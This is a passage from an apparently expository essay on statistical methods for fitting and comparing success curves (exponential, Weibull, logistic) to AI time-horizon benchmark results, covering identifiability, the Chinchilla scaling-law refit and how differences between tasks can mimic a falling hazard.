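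For the results at five and ten minutes, take an exponential with no ceiling and a model in which success is the same at every length. Each has one parameter, so neither has an advantage in flexibility. Their best fits are a half-life of 39 minutes and a success rate of 87.5%. A normal approximation gives this confusion table:

| | Exponential fits better | Constant success fits better |
|---|---|---|
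| Exponential generated the data | about 80% | about 20% |
| Constant success generated the data | about 20% | about 80% |

On the real results, the exponential's deviance is lower by 0.75. In the simulations, the difference averages about 2.8 in favour of the exponential when it is true and about 2.9 against it when it is false, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 in both cases. A difference of 0.75 is unremarkable in either case, so it is only weak evidence for the exponential. With 100 more runs at 60 minutes, the table would have almost no errors, because the exponential predicts 34% there.

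Each row of a confusion table gives the probability that each model fits best when a known model generated the data. An analyst who has found the best-fitting model needs the reverse, the probability that this model generated the data. Wilson and Collins show how much the two can differ, using five models of choices between slot machines. Their fitting procedure always recovered the simplest model, in which people press buttons at random, when that model had generated the data. But when this model fitted best, the probability that it had generated the data was only 54%, because noisy data from the other models often looked random too. The procedure recovered the most complex model only 30% of the time, but when that model fitted best, the probability that it had generated the data was 97%. The 54% and 97% figures assume that all five models were equally likely beforehand.

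The table also depends on the parameter values used in the simulation. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less random, the same five models became much easier to tell apart. Similarly, a table made with steep success curves would overstate how well an analyst can tell models apart when the curves are shallow. The method works with any criterion for choosing between models, including a held-out score. Its main limit is that it covers only the models on the list, so even if the table is perfect, a model that nobody tried might fit as well.

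### Comparing the posterior with the prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before seeing the data, and combines it with the likelihood to get a posterior. If a parameter's posterior looks much like its prior, the data added little information about that parameter.

Suppose that, before the runs at five and ten minutes, the analyst considers every ceiling between 0 and 1 equally likely and gives each doubling of the half-life equal probability, from 10 minutes up to some limit. The posterior median for the half-life is about 2.5 hours with a limit of 1,000 minutes, about 6 hours with 10,000 and about 17 hours with 100,000, so it depends largely on the analyst's choice of limit. The lower end of the 95% interval moves only from about 38 to 42 minutes across the three priors, so the data determine roughly how short the half-life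 can be.

The comparison of prior and posterior needs to cover each quantity the analyst intends to report, since the same data can inform one quantity and leave another unchanged from its prior. For example, in a model of accelerating growth, the data may not inform the singularity date, when the curve becomes infinite.

A parameter can also be unidentifiable when its posterior differs from its prior. In the earlier example of an AI system working in steps, the results determined only the product of the step rate and the error rate, about 0.0116 per minute. Suppose the prior allows between 0.1 and 10 steps per minute and an error rate between 0.01% and 10% per step. The posterior then excludes error rates below about 0.12%, because they would require more than 10 steps per minute. This makes it clearly narrower than the prior, but more runs would not narrow it further. The lower limit comes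 from the prior on step rates, and would be ten times lower if that prior allowed 100 steps per minute. Refitting with a different prior for the other parameters reveals this dependence.

### Loose parameters and tight predictions

In the profile table, the half-life ranges from under half an hour to infinity, while predicted success at 7.5 minutes hardly changes. Physicists and systems biologists call a model "sloppy" if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of parameters and only weakly on the rest. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) describe an earlier model of growth-factor signalling that gave precise predictions when fitted to all the data together, even though individual parameters remained very uncertain. They then tested 17 systems biology models and concluded that sloppiness was universal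 among such models, according to the review *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology*.

The eigenvalues of the information matrix measure sloppiness. In the half-life example, with the logarithms of c and h as parameters, they are about 1,476 and 1.1. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to a "stiff" combination of the parameters, which is nearly the logarithm of the success rate on a seven-minute task and has a standard error of about 2.6%. The smaller one corresponds to a "sloppy" combination, which is nearly the logarithm of h and has a standard error equivalent to a factor of about 2.6. Even this factor understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated from the local curvature of the log-likelihood.

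Sloppiness differs from non-identifiability. With 100 times as many runs, both eigenvalues would be 100 times larger. Their ratio would not change, so the model would be as sloppy as before, but the standard error of the half-life would fall to about 9%.

*The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes a risk of collecting new kinds of data to pin down the loose parameters. The new experiments can depend on mechanisms that the model omits and that did not matter in the old experiments, and the model then fits badly. For instance, an AI system may rarely need to recover from its own mistakes in five-minute tasks but regularly need to in 60-minute ones. The longer tasks would then show that the model needs another term, and the half-life that the analyst set out to measure might no longer describe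 anything.

### The Chinchilla refit

A well-known dispute in AI research shows what happens when the reported uncertainty comes from the optimiser instead of the data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a system's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and its training data:

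loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the system and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The formula determines how to divide a computing budget between a larger system and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best division and trained a system named Chinchilla according to their results. Fitting this formula was one of the three methods, and it gave a different answer from the other two.

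Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure. They left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

| Parameter | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
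| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.5126 | 0.02 |

The last row is the exponent for size. If it is 0.5, the best size and the best amount of data grow at the same rate as the budget increases. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for it. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, they calculated that the original precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. (They rounded the factor up to 50. Their own standard error gives about 46, and so about 500,000 runs, which is just as implausible.)

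One of the original authors later explained that their code averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the quantity being minimised so small that the optimiser stopped early. They had estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data. The optimiser stopped early in those refits too, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and the interval was extremely narrow. A profile likelihood from the same faulty optimiser might also have been misleading, but a recovery test with simulated data would have had a good chance of exposing the fault.

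The refitted formula is sloppy, but this is mostly harmless. The standard error of B is over 60% of its value, while the exponent for size has a standard error below 4%. The original parameters, with a B only a fifth as large, give nearly the same loss in the middle of the data. For a system with 10 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, the original formula gives 2.160 and the refit 2.175. But at Chinchilla's scale the original implied about 70 training tokens per weight, while the refit implies about 20, which matches the other two methods and the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found its advice on dividing the budget robust.

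Extrapolation to much larger computing budgets is far less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the usual fitting procedure on four published data sets, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, and searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, the best-case and worst-case predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

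Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, because the usual procedure had stopped between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible fitting error. To remove that source, Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the parameter space into boxes, calculated a lower bound on the error in each, and discarded the boxes that could not contain a good fit. On a simulated data set, two fits provably within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 74.6. However, a 1% margin is not a confidence limit, and they did not model the random variation between training runs. The size of that variation determines how many of these fits the data exclude, and it could be measured by repeating the training runs with different random seeds.

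## Comparing rival success curves on the same results

A profile likelihood describes only one model. To learn whether another model would explain the results equally well, an analyst has to fit both and compare them. For METR's results, most of the discussion has been about three success curves. In the table, h is the 50% time horizon under every curve.

| Curve | Success on a task of human time t | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
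|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(−t/h) | 0.32 × h | 0.0145 × h |
| Weibull, shape k | 2^(−(t/h)^k) | 0.32^(1/k) × h | 0.0145^(1/k) × h |
| Logistic, slope b | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b) | 0.25^(1/b) × h | 0.0101^(1/b) × h |

The exponential is Ord's constant-hazard curve. The Weibull curve, which is standard in survival analysis, adds a shape parameter k that sets how the hazard changes with time, and it equals the exponential when k = 1. If the curve describes what happens inside each task, k = 0.7 means that the hazard falls by 19% with every doubling of the time worked.

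METR's logistic curve can be interpreted without a hazard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post replying to Ord, starts from the model behind Elo ratings in chess, in which a player of strength A beats a player of strength B with probability A/(A + B). If the AI system has strength h^b and the task has strength t^b, this formula becomes METR's curve. A longer task is then a stronger opponent, and the system does not fail at any particular minute. According to the post, this account explains the data about as well as a constant hazard does.

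### Likelihood with a penalty for parameters

The Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which considers both exponential decay and METR's logistic for results on mathematical problems, describes the logistic's extra parameter for each AI system as the price of its flexibility. Two common criteria put a number on that price:

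AIC = 2m − 2 ln L

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

Here L is the highest likelihood the curve reaches, m is its number of parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. An extra parameter has to reduce −2 ln L by more than 2 to improve the AIC, and by more than ln n to improve the BIC.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 runs at each of three task lengths and succeeds in 77 at 15 minutes, 50 at one hour and 16 at four hours. The table gives the three best fits, with −2 ln L shown relative to its value for a model that matches all three success rates exactly.

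| Curve | Best fit | −2 ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h = 70 minutes | 11.7 | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| Weibull | h = 60 minutes, k = 0.70 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 11.4 |
| Logistic | h = 53 minutes, b = 1.03 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 12.1 |

The exponential is clearly worse than the other two on both criteria. It falls too steeply, predicting 86% success at 15 minutes and 9% at four hours. The Weibull and logistic curves have two parameters each, so their penalties cancel, and the remaining difference in likelihood, 0.7, is too small to matter.

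These calculations assume 300 independent runs. If each group of 100 came from only 12 or 13 tasks, with about eight runs per task that all had the same outcome, the results would contain about an eighth as much information. The exponential's disadvantage in −2 ln L would shrink from 11.7 to about 1.5, and the AIC would then favour it. METR's results show some of this dependence. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent and the logistic fit were right, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task should be unanimous, but 83% are. The BIC also depends on what n counts. With 228 tasks and eight runs each, ln n is 7.5 for runs, 5.4 for tasks and 4.4 for the 79 families. METR also weights by family size, so its weighted sum is not a log-likelihood and neither criterion is exactly justified for its fits.

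### From the exponential to the Weibull

Ord compared the exponential curve with METR's logistic curve only by eye, on plots for six AI systems, and left a formal comparison to later work. Gus Hamilton made one in January 2026, fitting Weibull and logistic curves to METR's results. According to Zhao, Hamilton found a Weibull shape parameter near 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems.

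These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he grants that a better fit by the more general curve would prove little, but he finds it convincing that every system's shape parameter was significantly below 1. The Weibull therefore describes how success falls across METR's tasks better than the exponential does. We cannot tell from the curve whether any system's hazard really falls during a task.

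The human results depart furthest from the exponential curve. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling the task length squares the success rate, so the predicted rate at 12 hours is 0.4%. Ord's first paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate with each doubling instead. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.37 predicts 22%.

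Hamilton compared the Weibull with the logistic and found that each curve fitted better for seven AI systems. In a model of all the systems together, the logistic had a slightly better BIC. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data.

### Scores on task families left out of the fit

Cross-validation replaces the penalty with scores on held-out results. The analyst repeats the split until every result has been held out once. For METR's data, whole task families have to be held out together. If one version of a task stays in the fit while a near-copy is held out, a flexible curve can improve its held-out score by closely fitting the system's result on the first version.

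The analyst also needs a rule for scoring predictions. If a curve gave a run a success probability p, two common rules are

log score = −ln p for a success, −ln(1 − p) for a failure

Brier score = (1 − p)² for a success, p² for a failure

Lower scores are better, and both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of runs. Predicting 80% gives an expected log score of 0.500 and a Brier score of 0.160, while predicting 90% gives 0.545 and 0.170. Counting how often the more likely outcome occurs would not distinguish the two forecasts, because both rate success as more likely than failure on every run.

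The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. The log score penalty for a failure is 4.6 if the curve assigned success a probability of 99%, and 6.9 if it assigned 99.9%. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.980 and 0.998. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore decide a comparison by log score while hardly affecting one by Brier score.

A difference in average score also needs a standard error. The usual method is to calculate the difference between the two curves' scores within each family and measure how much it varies across families. This removes the variation from families that both curves predict badly. Suppose one curve's Brier score is better by 0.003 on average across 79 families, and the standard deviation of the family differences is 0.02. The standard error is 0.02/√79, or 0.0023, and the 95% interval runs from −0.0014 to 0.0074. Since the interval includes zero,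 the comparison does not establish which curve is better, even if it used many thousands of runs.

In a personal project, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) compared METR's logistic with an isotonic curve, which can take any shape as long as it never rises with task length. In five-fold cross-validation on 18 AI systems, the isotonic curve had a Brier score of 0.1115, against 0.1212 for the logistic (lower is better), and Gulyas concluded that it should replace the logistic. But Gulyas doesn't report a standard error or say whether the folds kept task families together. With 79 families, the 95% confidence interval for a difference of 0.0097 would exclude zero only if the per-family differences had a standard deviation below about 0.044. METR also tried an isotonic curve, leaving out whole families, and did not list it among the methods that predicted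 about as well as the logistic. The results could differ because Gulyas's folds put near-identical tasks in both the training and test data, though the two comparisons also used different sets of systems.

### METR's eleven alternatives

The alternatives in METR's March 2026 note mostly address one weakness of the logistic curve. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. If a curve predicts 99.9% and one run in ten fails, those ten runs add 6.9 to the total log score, compared with 3.3 if the curve predicts 90%. A shallower slope reduces this penalty, so the fit ends up with one. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there are few results on long tasks to keep a strong system's curve steep. The curve flattens there too, and the system's 50% horizon gets longer.

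Barry measured this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change could only improve the system's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The 12-hour estimate therefore depended partly on failures at tasks that take minutes or seconds.

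Some of the eleven alternatives allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. One multiplies the logistic curve by 0.995, so that success is never certain, and a variant of it also allows for correlation between runs of the same task. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly and gives 95.4% for an input where the logistic gives 99.9%. Two methods minimise squared error instead of the log score, and one uses a Weibull curve, taken from survival analysis. Four more fit the data without a fixed formula, using a local smoother, a monotone spline (a smooth curve joined from short pieces), an isotonic curve and a rolling average. The last keeps the logistic but gives all AI systems the same slope.

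For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most other systems' horizons changed less. The alternatives usually gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon than the standard fit. Their estimates mostly stayed within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction because there are few tasks.

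For four of the curves, Barry gives horizons corrected for noise in the human times and the percentage change the correction made. Reversing that change gives the uncorrected values in this table. All of them are approximate except the standard fit's 50% horizon.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic times 0.995 | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
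| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic with the shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

The shared slope had the best held-out score on both the log and squared-error measures. Barry arrived at it because of a mistake in METR's fitting code. Until March 2026, the code included a penalty that pulled each slope towards zero, which had raised the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to about 20%. Barry saw no good reason to pull slopes towards zero but thought it might make sense to pull them towards their average. Predictions kept improving as that pull became stronger, and in the limit every system has the same slope.

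This does not prove that the slopes are equal. With so few tasks, estimating a separate slope for each system can add more error than ignoring a real difference would. However, Hamilton's results also suggest that the slopes are similar. Ord notes that the Weibull shapes cluster around 0.6 and changed little over the years, while the scale of the curve, which sets the horizon, improved greatly.

The slope also determines how the reported horizons relate to each other. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit high and low success rates separately. A system that improves on tasks near its 20% horizon can therefore get a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on any task. METR recommends a monotone spline for anyone with a large enough benchmark,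 but says its own suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

### A bend shared by all AI systems

METR's splines had to learn a separate shape for each AI system. Nguyen and Fithian avoided most of that cost by fitting one shape to all 26 systems together. Their Model 1 is

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

where α is the system's ability, β is the shared slope and f is a rising curve that converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, this is the shared-slope logistic. They fix the zero point and unit of f by setting its value at the shortest and longest tasks.

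Model 2 is an item response model in which each task has its own latent difficulty. These difficulties scatter around f, and tasks in the same family share part of that scatter. The model also allows runs of one system on one task to be more alike than the task's difficulty alone would explain, so it gives less weight to repeated runs.

To test the curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used the log score, the Brier score and two scores that directly measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer task. The expected penalties for the two errors are equal where the success rate is 80%, so the expected total is lowest when the horizon is at the true crossing point. For the 50% horizon, both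 penalties are 0.5. To reduce noise, they averaged each horizon score over nearby success levels. They calculated all four scores with three different weightings of large and small families, which gives twelve measures.

The shared-slope logistic beat METR's separate slopes on eleven of the twelve measures, all except the score for the 50% horizon with every task weighted equally. Both new models beat the shared-slope logistic on all twelve. These twelve results are weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be, because every measure scores predictions of the same runs. Nguyen and Fithian also give 80% and 95% intervals for each difference, with the family as the unit. Most of the intervals for individual AI systems include zero, so the evidence for the new models comes from the results for all systems together.

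The improvement comes mainly from the nearly flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes. Many tasks in METR's suite have human times in this range, and AI systems from the GPT-4 period have 50% horizons there, at 2 to 15 minutes. A straight line therefore misplaces their horizons, in some cases by enough that the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The exponential and Weibull curves also lack a flat stretch in the middle, so they should have the same problem. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so this comparison gives little basis for choosing among them there.

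The bend also changes what a longer horizon means. Increases from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier. They also found that METR's published horizons match Model 2's abilities, after rescaling, almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match Model 2's own horizons. METR's numbers may therefore be better measures of general ability on this suite than of the task length at which a system succeeds half the time.

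A free conversion curve f makes it harder to tell the logistic from the Weibull. With a suitable f, either formula can produce any smoothly falling success curve for a single AI system, so only differences between systems can distinguish the two formulas. At every task length, the logistic version requires the same gap in log-odds between two systems, while the Weibull version requires the same ratio between the logarithms of their success rates. Nguyen and Fithian fitted only logistic versions, so their result ranks shapes of f but doesn't show whether the logistic or the Weibull fits better.

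### Where the logistic and the Weibull diverge

A logistic curve with slope 0.856 and a Weibull curve with shape 0.7 can give the same values for both horizons that METR reports. If both curves have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, both have an 80% horizon of 11.9 minutes.

| Human time | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 1 minute | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| 11.9 minutes | 80% | 80% |
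| 30 minutes | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23.4% | 16.1% |
| 8 hours | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| 16 hours | 8.5% | 0.8% |

The 10% horizon is about 13 hours on the logistic curve and 5.6 hours on the Weibull. The 99% horizon is 17 seconds on the logistic and 8.5 seconds on the Weibull.

Held-out scores cannot easily separate two such curves. If one curve is true, using the other raises the expected Brier score by the squared difference between their probabilities. From one minute to one hour, the curves differ by at most about one percentage point, which adds no more than about 0.0001 to a score that was around 0.12 for the logistic in Gulyas's comparison. On eight-hour tasks the difference adds nearly 0.009, so the evidence would have to come from such long tasks. But eight hours is eight times this system's 50% horizon. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, the equivalent task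 would take 96 hours, more than three times as long as any task in the suite.

At the short end, the curves give horizons that differ by a factor of two but nearly the same success rates. METR estimates in its note on limitations that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Even with 300 independent 17-second tasks, the logistic curve predicts three failures on average and the Weibull five, and chance could easily produce either number under either curve. If errors in design or scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, no system could exceed 98% success, and every 99% horizon would be zero. METR does not report 99% horizons on its public tracker, saying that they would require many more very short tasks and are sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method.

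The gap can also be larger than a factor of two, because those two curves agree at 80% by construction, and curves fitted to the same results need not agree there. In the example with 300 runs, the fitted logistic has a 99% horizon of 36 seconds and the Weibull 8.5 seconds, although their AIC values differ by only 0.7. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. For Claude Opus 4.6, the approximate 50% and 80% horizons from METR's trial imply a 99% horizon of about 8 seconds on the Weibull curve, 19 seconds on the logistic with its own slope and 2 minutes on the logistic with the shared slope. The three curves nevertheless had similar held-out scores.

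## Separating failure within a task from differences between tasks

Ord concluded from Weibull shapes below 1 that an AI agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. But the success curve is based only on whether each run succeeded, not on when failed runs went wrong. The hazard is inferred by comparing success rates on shorter and longer tasks, so its apparent fall could instead reflect other differences between those tasks.

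### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

Suppose that, at every task length, an AI system has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 180 minutes on the rest. Each task then has a constant hazard, 3.5% a minute for the hard tasks and 0.4% for the easy ones. An analyst who can't tell the two kinds apart sees only the pooled success rate and calculates the hazard from how fast that rate falls as tasks get longer.

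| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Pooled success | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.9% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 79.4% | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 50% | 25.1% | 0.4% |

In the example, the pooled hazard falls from 1.9% to 0.4% a minute over three hours, although no task's hazard changes. At three hours nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the pooled hazard is close to theirs. A Weibull curve that matches the pooled success rates at 20 minutes and three hours has a shape of 0.64, even though each task has a constant hazard and therefore a shape of 1. Ord gives about 0.6 as the typical value for AI systems.

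Ord warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average over the suite will show a declining hazard even when every task has a constant one. The 2026 post does not discuss this again. In the 2025 paper, Ord also applies the point to METR's human results, which pool people of different ability as well as different tasks, whereas each AI curve describes one system. The lower Weibull shape for humans may therefore come from this extra variety rather than from people being better at recovering from mistakes.

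### Which curves a mix of constant hazards can produce

The two-group example only approximates a Weibull curve, but a suitable mix of constant hazards can match one exactly. The proof uses complete monotonicity. A success curve is completely monotone if it never rises, its rate of decline never increases, and its higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign. Every exponential success curve has this property, and so does any average of them. Conversely, by Bernstein's theorem, any completely monotone curve that starts at 100% is an average of exponentials with a unique set of weights.

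Zhao applies the theorem to the curves in the METR debate. The functions e^(−u) and 1/(1 + u) are both completely monotone, and they remain so if u is replaced by (t/h)^b with b at most 1. This substitution turns the first function into the Weibull curve and the second into METR's logistic. A suite of constant-hazard tasks could therefore exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with a shape of at most 1, or any logistic with a slope of at most 1.

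For a Weibull curve with shape 0.5 and a 60-minute horizon, the required mix gives each task a half-life of 173 × z² minutes, where z is drawn for each task from a standard normal distribution. A quarter of the tasks then have half-lives below 18 minutes, and a quarter above 229 minutes. This spread is wide, but not implausible for a suite that includes both cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning projects.

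Falling and rising hazards can also produce the same curve, and Zhao gives the exact limits. The within-task shape w is below 1 if the hazard falls during a task, 1 if it stays constant, and above 1 if it rises. In Zhao's family of models, where tasks differ by a factor called frailty in survival analysis, any w of at least k can produce a Weibull curve with shape k, and any w of at least b a logistic curve with slope b.

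Differences between tasks can only make the pooled hazard fall faster or rise more slowly than the hazard within each task, so the data set a lower limit on w but no upper limit. For example, a Weibull shape of 0.6 fitted to the pooled data shows only that w is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and large differences between them, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.532.

A logistic slope above 1 is more informative, because the pooled hazard then rises at first. No mix of constant hazards can produce that rise, so w must be above 1. The slope is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, so readers can check it from published horizons. For METR's older release, Zhao's fits give slopes of 1.11 for GPT-5 and 1.07 for OpenAI's o3, without intervals. The logistic fit thus implies rising hazards for GPT-5, while a Weibull fit with a shape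 below 1 permits constant or falling ones. The two curves are nearly indistinguishable, so the limit on w depends on which one the analyst prefers.

### A parallel case in repeated sampling

In some experiments, researchers let a language model attempt each mathematics problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. They know that the chance of success on each problem stays constant across attempts, but the average over problems suggests otherwise. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with n. Earlier researchers found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the average failure rate when failures are rare, falls far more slowly, as a power of n.

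*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) resolved the puzzle with results from the Pythia family of language models on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The decline was exponential on each problem, as the formula requires. The power law appeared only in the average, because a few problems with extremely low success rates made up more and more of the remaining failures.

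The simplest version assumes that single-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average failure rate after n attempts is then 1/(n + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. On a single problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the same increase in attempts cuts the failure rate from 37% to 0.004%. In the pooled results, the first attempt succeeds 50% of the time, but after 100 failures the next attempt succeeds only about 1% of the time, because the problems that are still unsolved are harder. The chance of success on each problem stays the same from one attempt to the next, though the pooled results might suggest that it falls.

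Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the average falls as n^(−a) if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). On simulated data, estimating the exponent from the distribution of single-attempt success rates had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the aggregate curve. They can use the average to infer how problems differ because they already know what happens on each problem. Analysts of METR's curve, however, know neither how the hazard changes within a task nor how tasks differ.

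### What extra assumptions buy

Demographers met this problem when they studied mortality. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, concluded that life tables that ignore differences in frailty underestimate how fast individuals age. The frail die first, so the survivors at each age are less frail on average than the original group. Vaupel and Yashin (1983), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected similar cases, including former prisoners whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. If 60% of them have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01, the pooled hazard starts at 0.04 and falls towards 0.01, although each person's hazard stays constant. In another example, the pooled failure rate of a batch of devices falls for a while because the worst devices break early, even though no device becomes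 more reliable.

Omitting differences between tasks always biases the estimated hazard in the same direction. According to Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, the estimate rises more slowly or falls faster than the true hazard. Checking for these differences is therefore most important when the estimated hazard falls.

Economists studying unemployment asked whether people become less employable the longer they are out of work, or whether the most employable find jobs first. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that researchers can distinguish these explanations if the data include explanatory variables that affect the hazard. Suppose that taking away a tool doubles an AI system's hazard on every task in the two-group example. The pooled hazard also doubles on very short tasks, but at one hour it is only 1.14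 times as high as with the tool, because a smaller share of the successes without the tool comes from hard tasks. If all tasks were alike and the hazard fell within each task, the ratio would be 2 at every length.

*The Singularity of the Information Matrix of the Mixed Proportional Hazard Model* (Ridder and Woutersen, 2003) sets out the further assumptions this result needs. The variable must multiply every hazard by the same factor, frailty must be independent of the variable, and the average frailty must be finite. Ridder and Woutersen also show that the last condition can be replaced by requiring the hazard to start at a finite value above zero. *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) gives other conditions, including some for models with no explanatory variables, provided that the hazard follows a known formula.

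Conditions of this kind can determine the answer alone. Suppose the success curve is logistic with slope 0.8 and each task's hazard follows a power of time, as in Zhao's family. If the average frailty is finite, only w = 0.8 is possible, so the hazard falls within each task. If the hazard has to start at a finite value above zero, only w = 1 is possible, so the hazard is constant. Both conditions look like technicalities, and the success curve is the same under both. An infinite average frailty is also less strange than it sounds, because a task that a system can never solve has in effect an infinite hazard.

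This sort of identification can also be useless in practice. Ridder and Woutersen report that when the within-task hazard has the Weibull form and the average frailty is finite, estimates may improve only with the logarithm of the sample size. If the error is proportional to 1/ln n, halving it requires squaring the sample size, for instance from a thousand observations to a million. The difficulty disappears when the data include two or more spells of unemployment for the same person with the same frailty. A second spell also lets researchers test the model. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) did so with two observations per individual and rejected the standard model for their data.

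### What repeated runs add

In METR's data, another run of the same task serves as the second spell. If a task's cumulative hazard (its hazard summed over its length) is C, one run succeeds with probability e^(−C) and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2C). Two successes are therefore as likely as one success on a task with twice the cumulative hazard, which is a task twice as long if the hazard is constant. In the two-group example, both runs succeed on 32.3% of one-hour tasks, the same rate at which single runs succeed on two-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike and the hazard fell within each, both runs would succeed only 21.1% of the time, the square of the 45.9% single-run success rate on one-hour tasks.

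Zhao proves the general version. If S(t) is the success curve for single runs, then

probability that two runs both succeed = S(2^(1/w) × t)

The curve for two successes is therefore the original curve shifted left by some factor, and w can be calculated from that factor. With w = 2 the factor is 1.41, with w = 1 it is 2, and with w = 0.8 it is 2.38.

METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed at about another third, which allows a rough check. The next table gives the expected outcomes for tasks at the horizon, assuming eight independent runs per task and a logistic curve with slope 1.

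| What lies behind the curve | Always succeeds | Always fails | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical tasks, falling hazard | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| Different tasks, constant hazard (w = 1) | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Different tasks, rising hazard (w = 2) | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| Different tasks, rising hazard (w = 3) | 33% | 38% | 29% |

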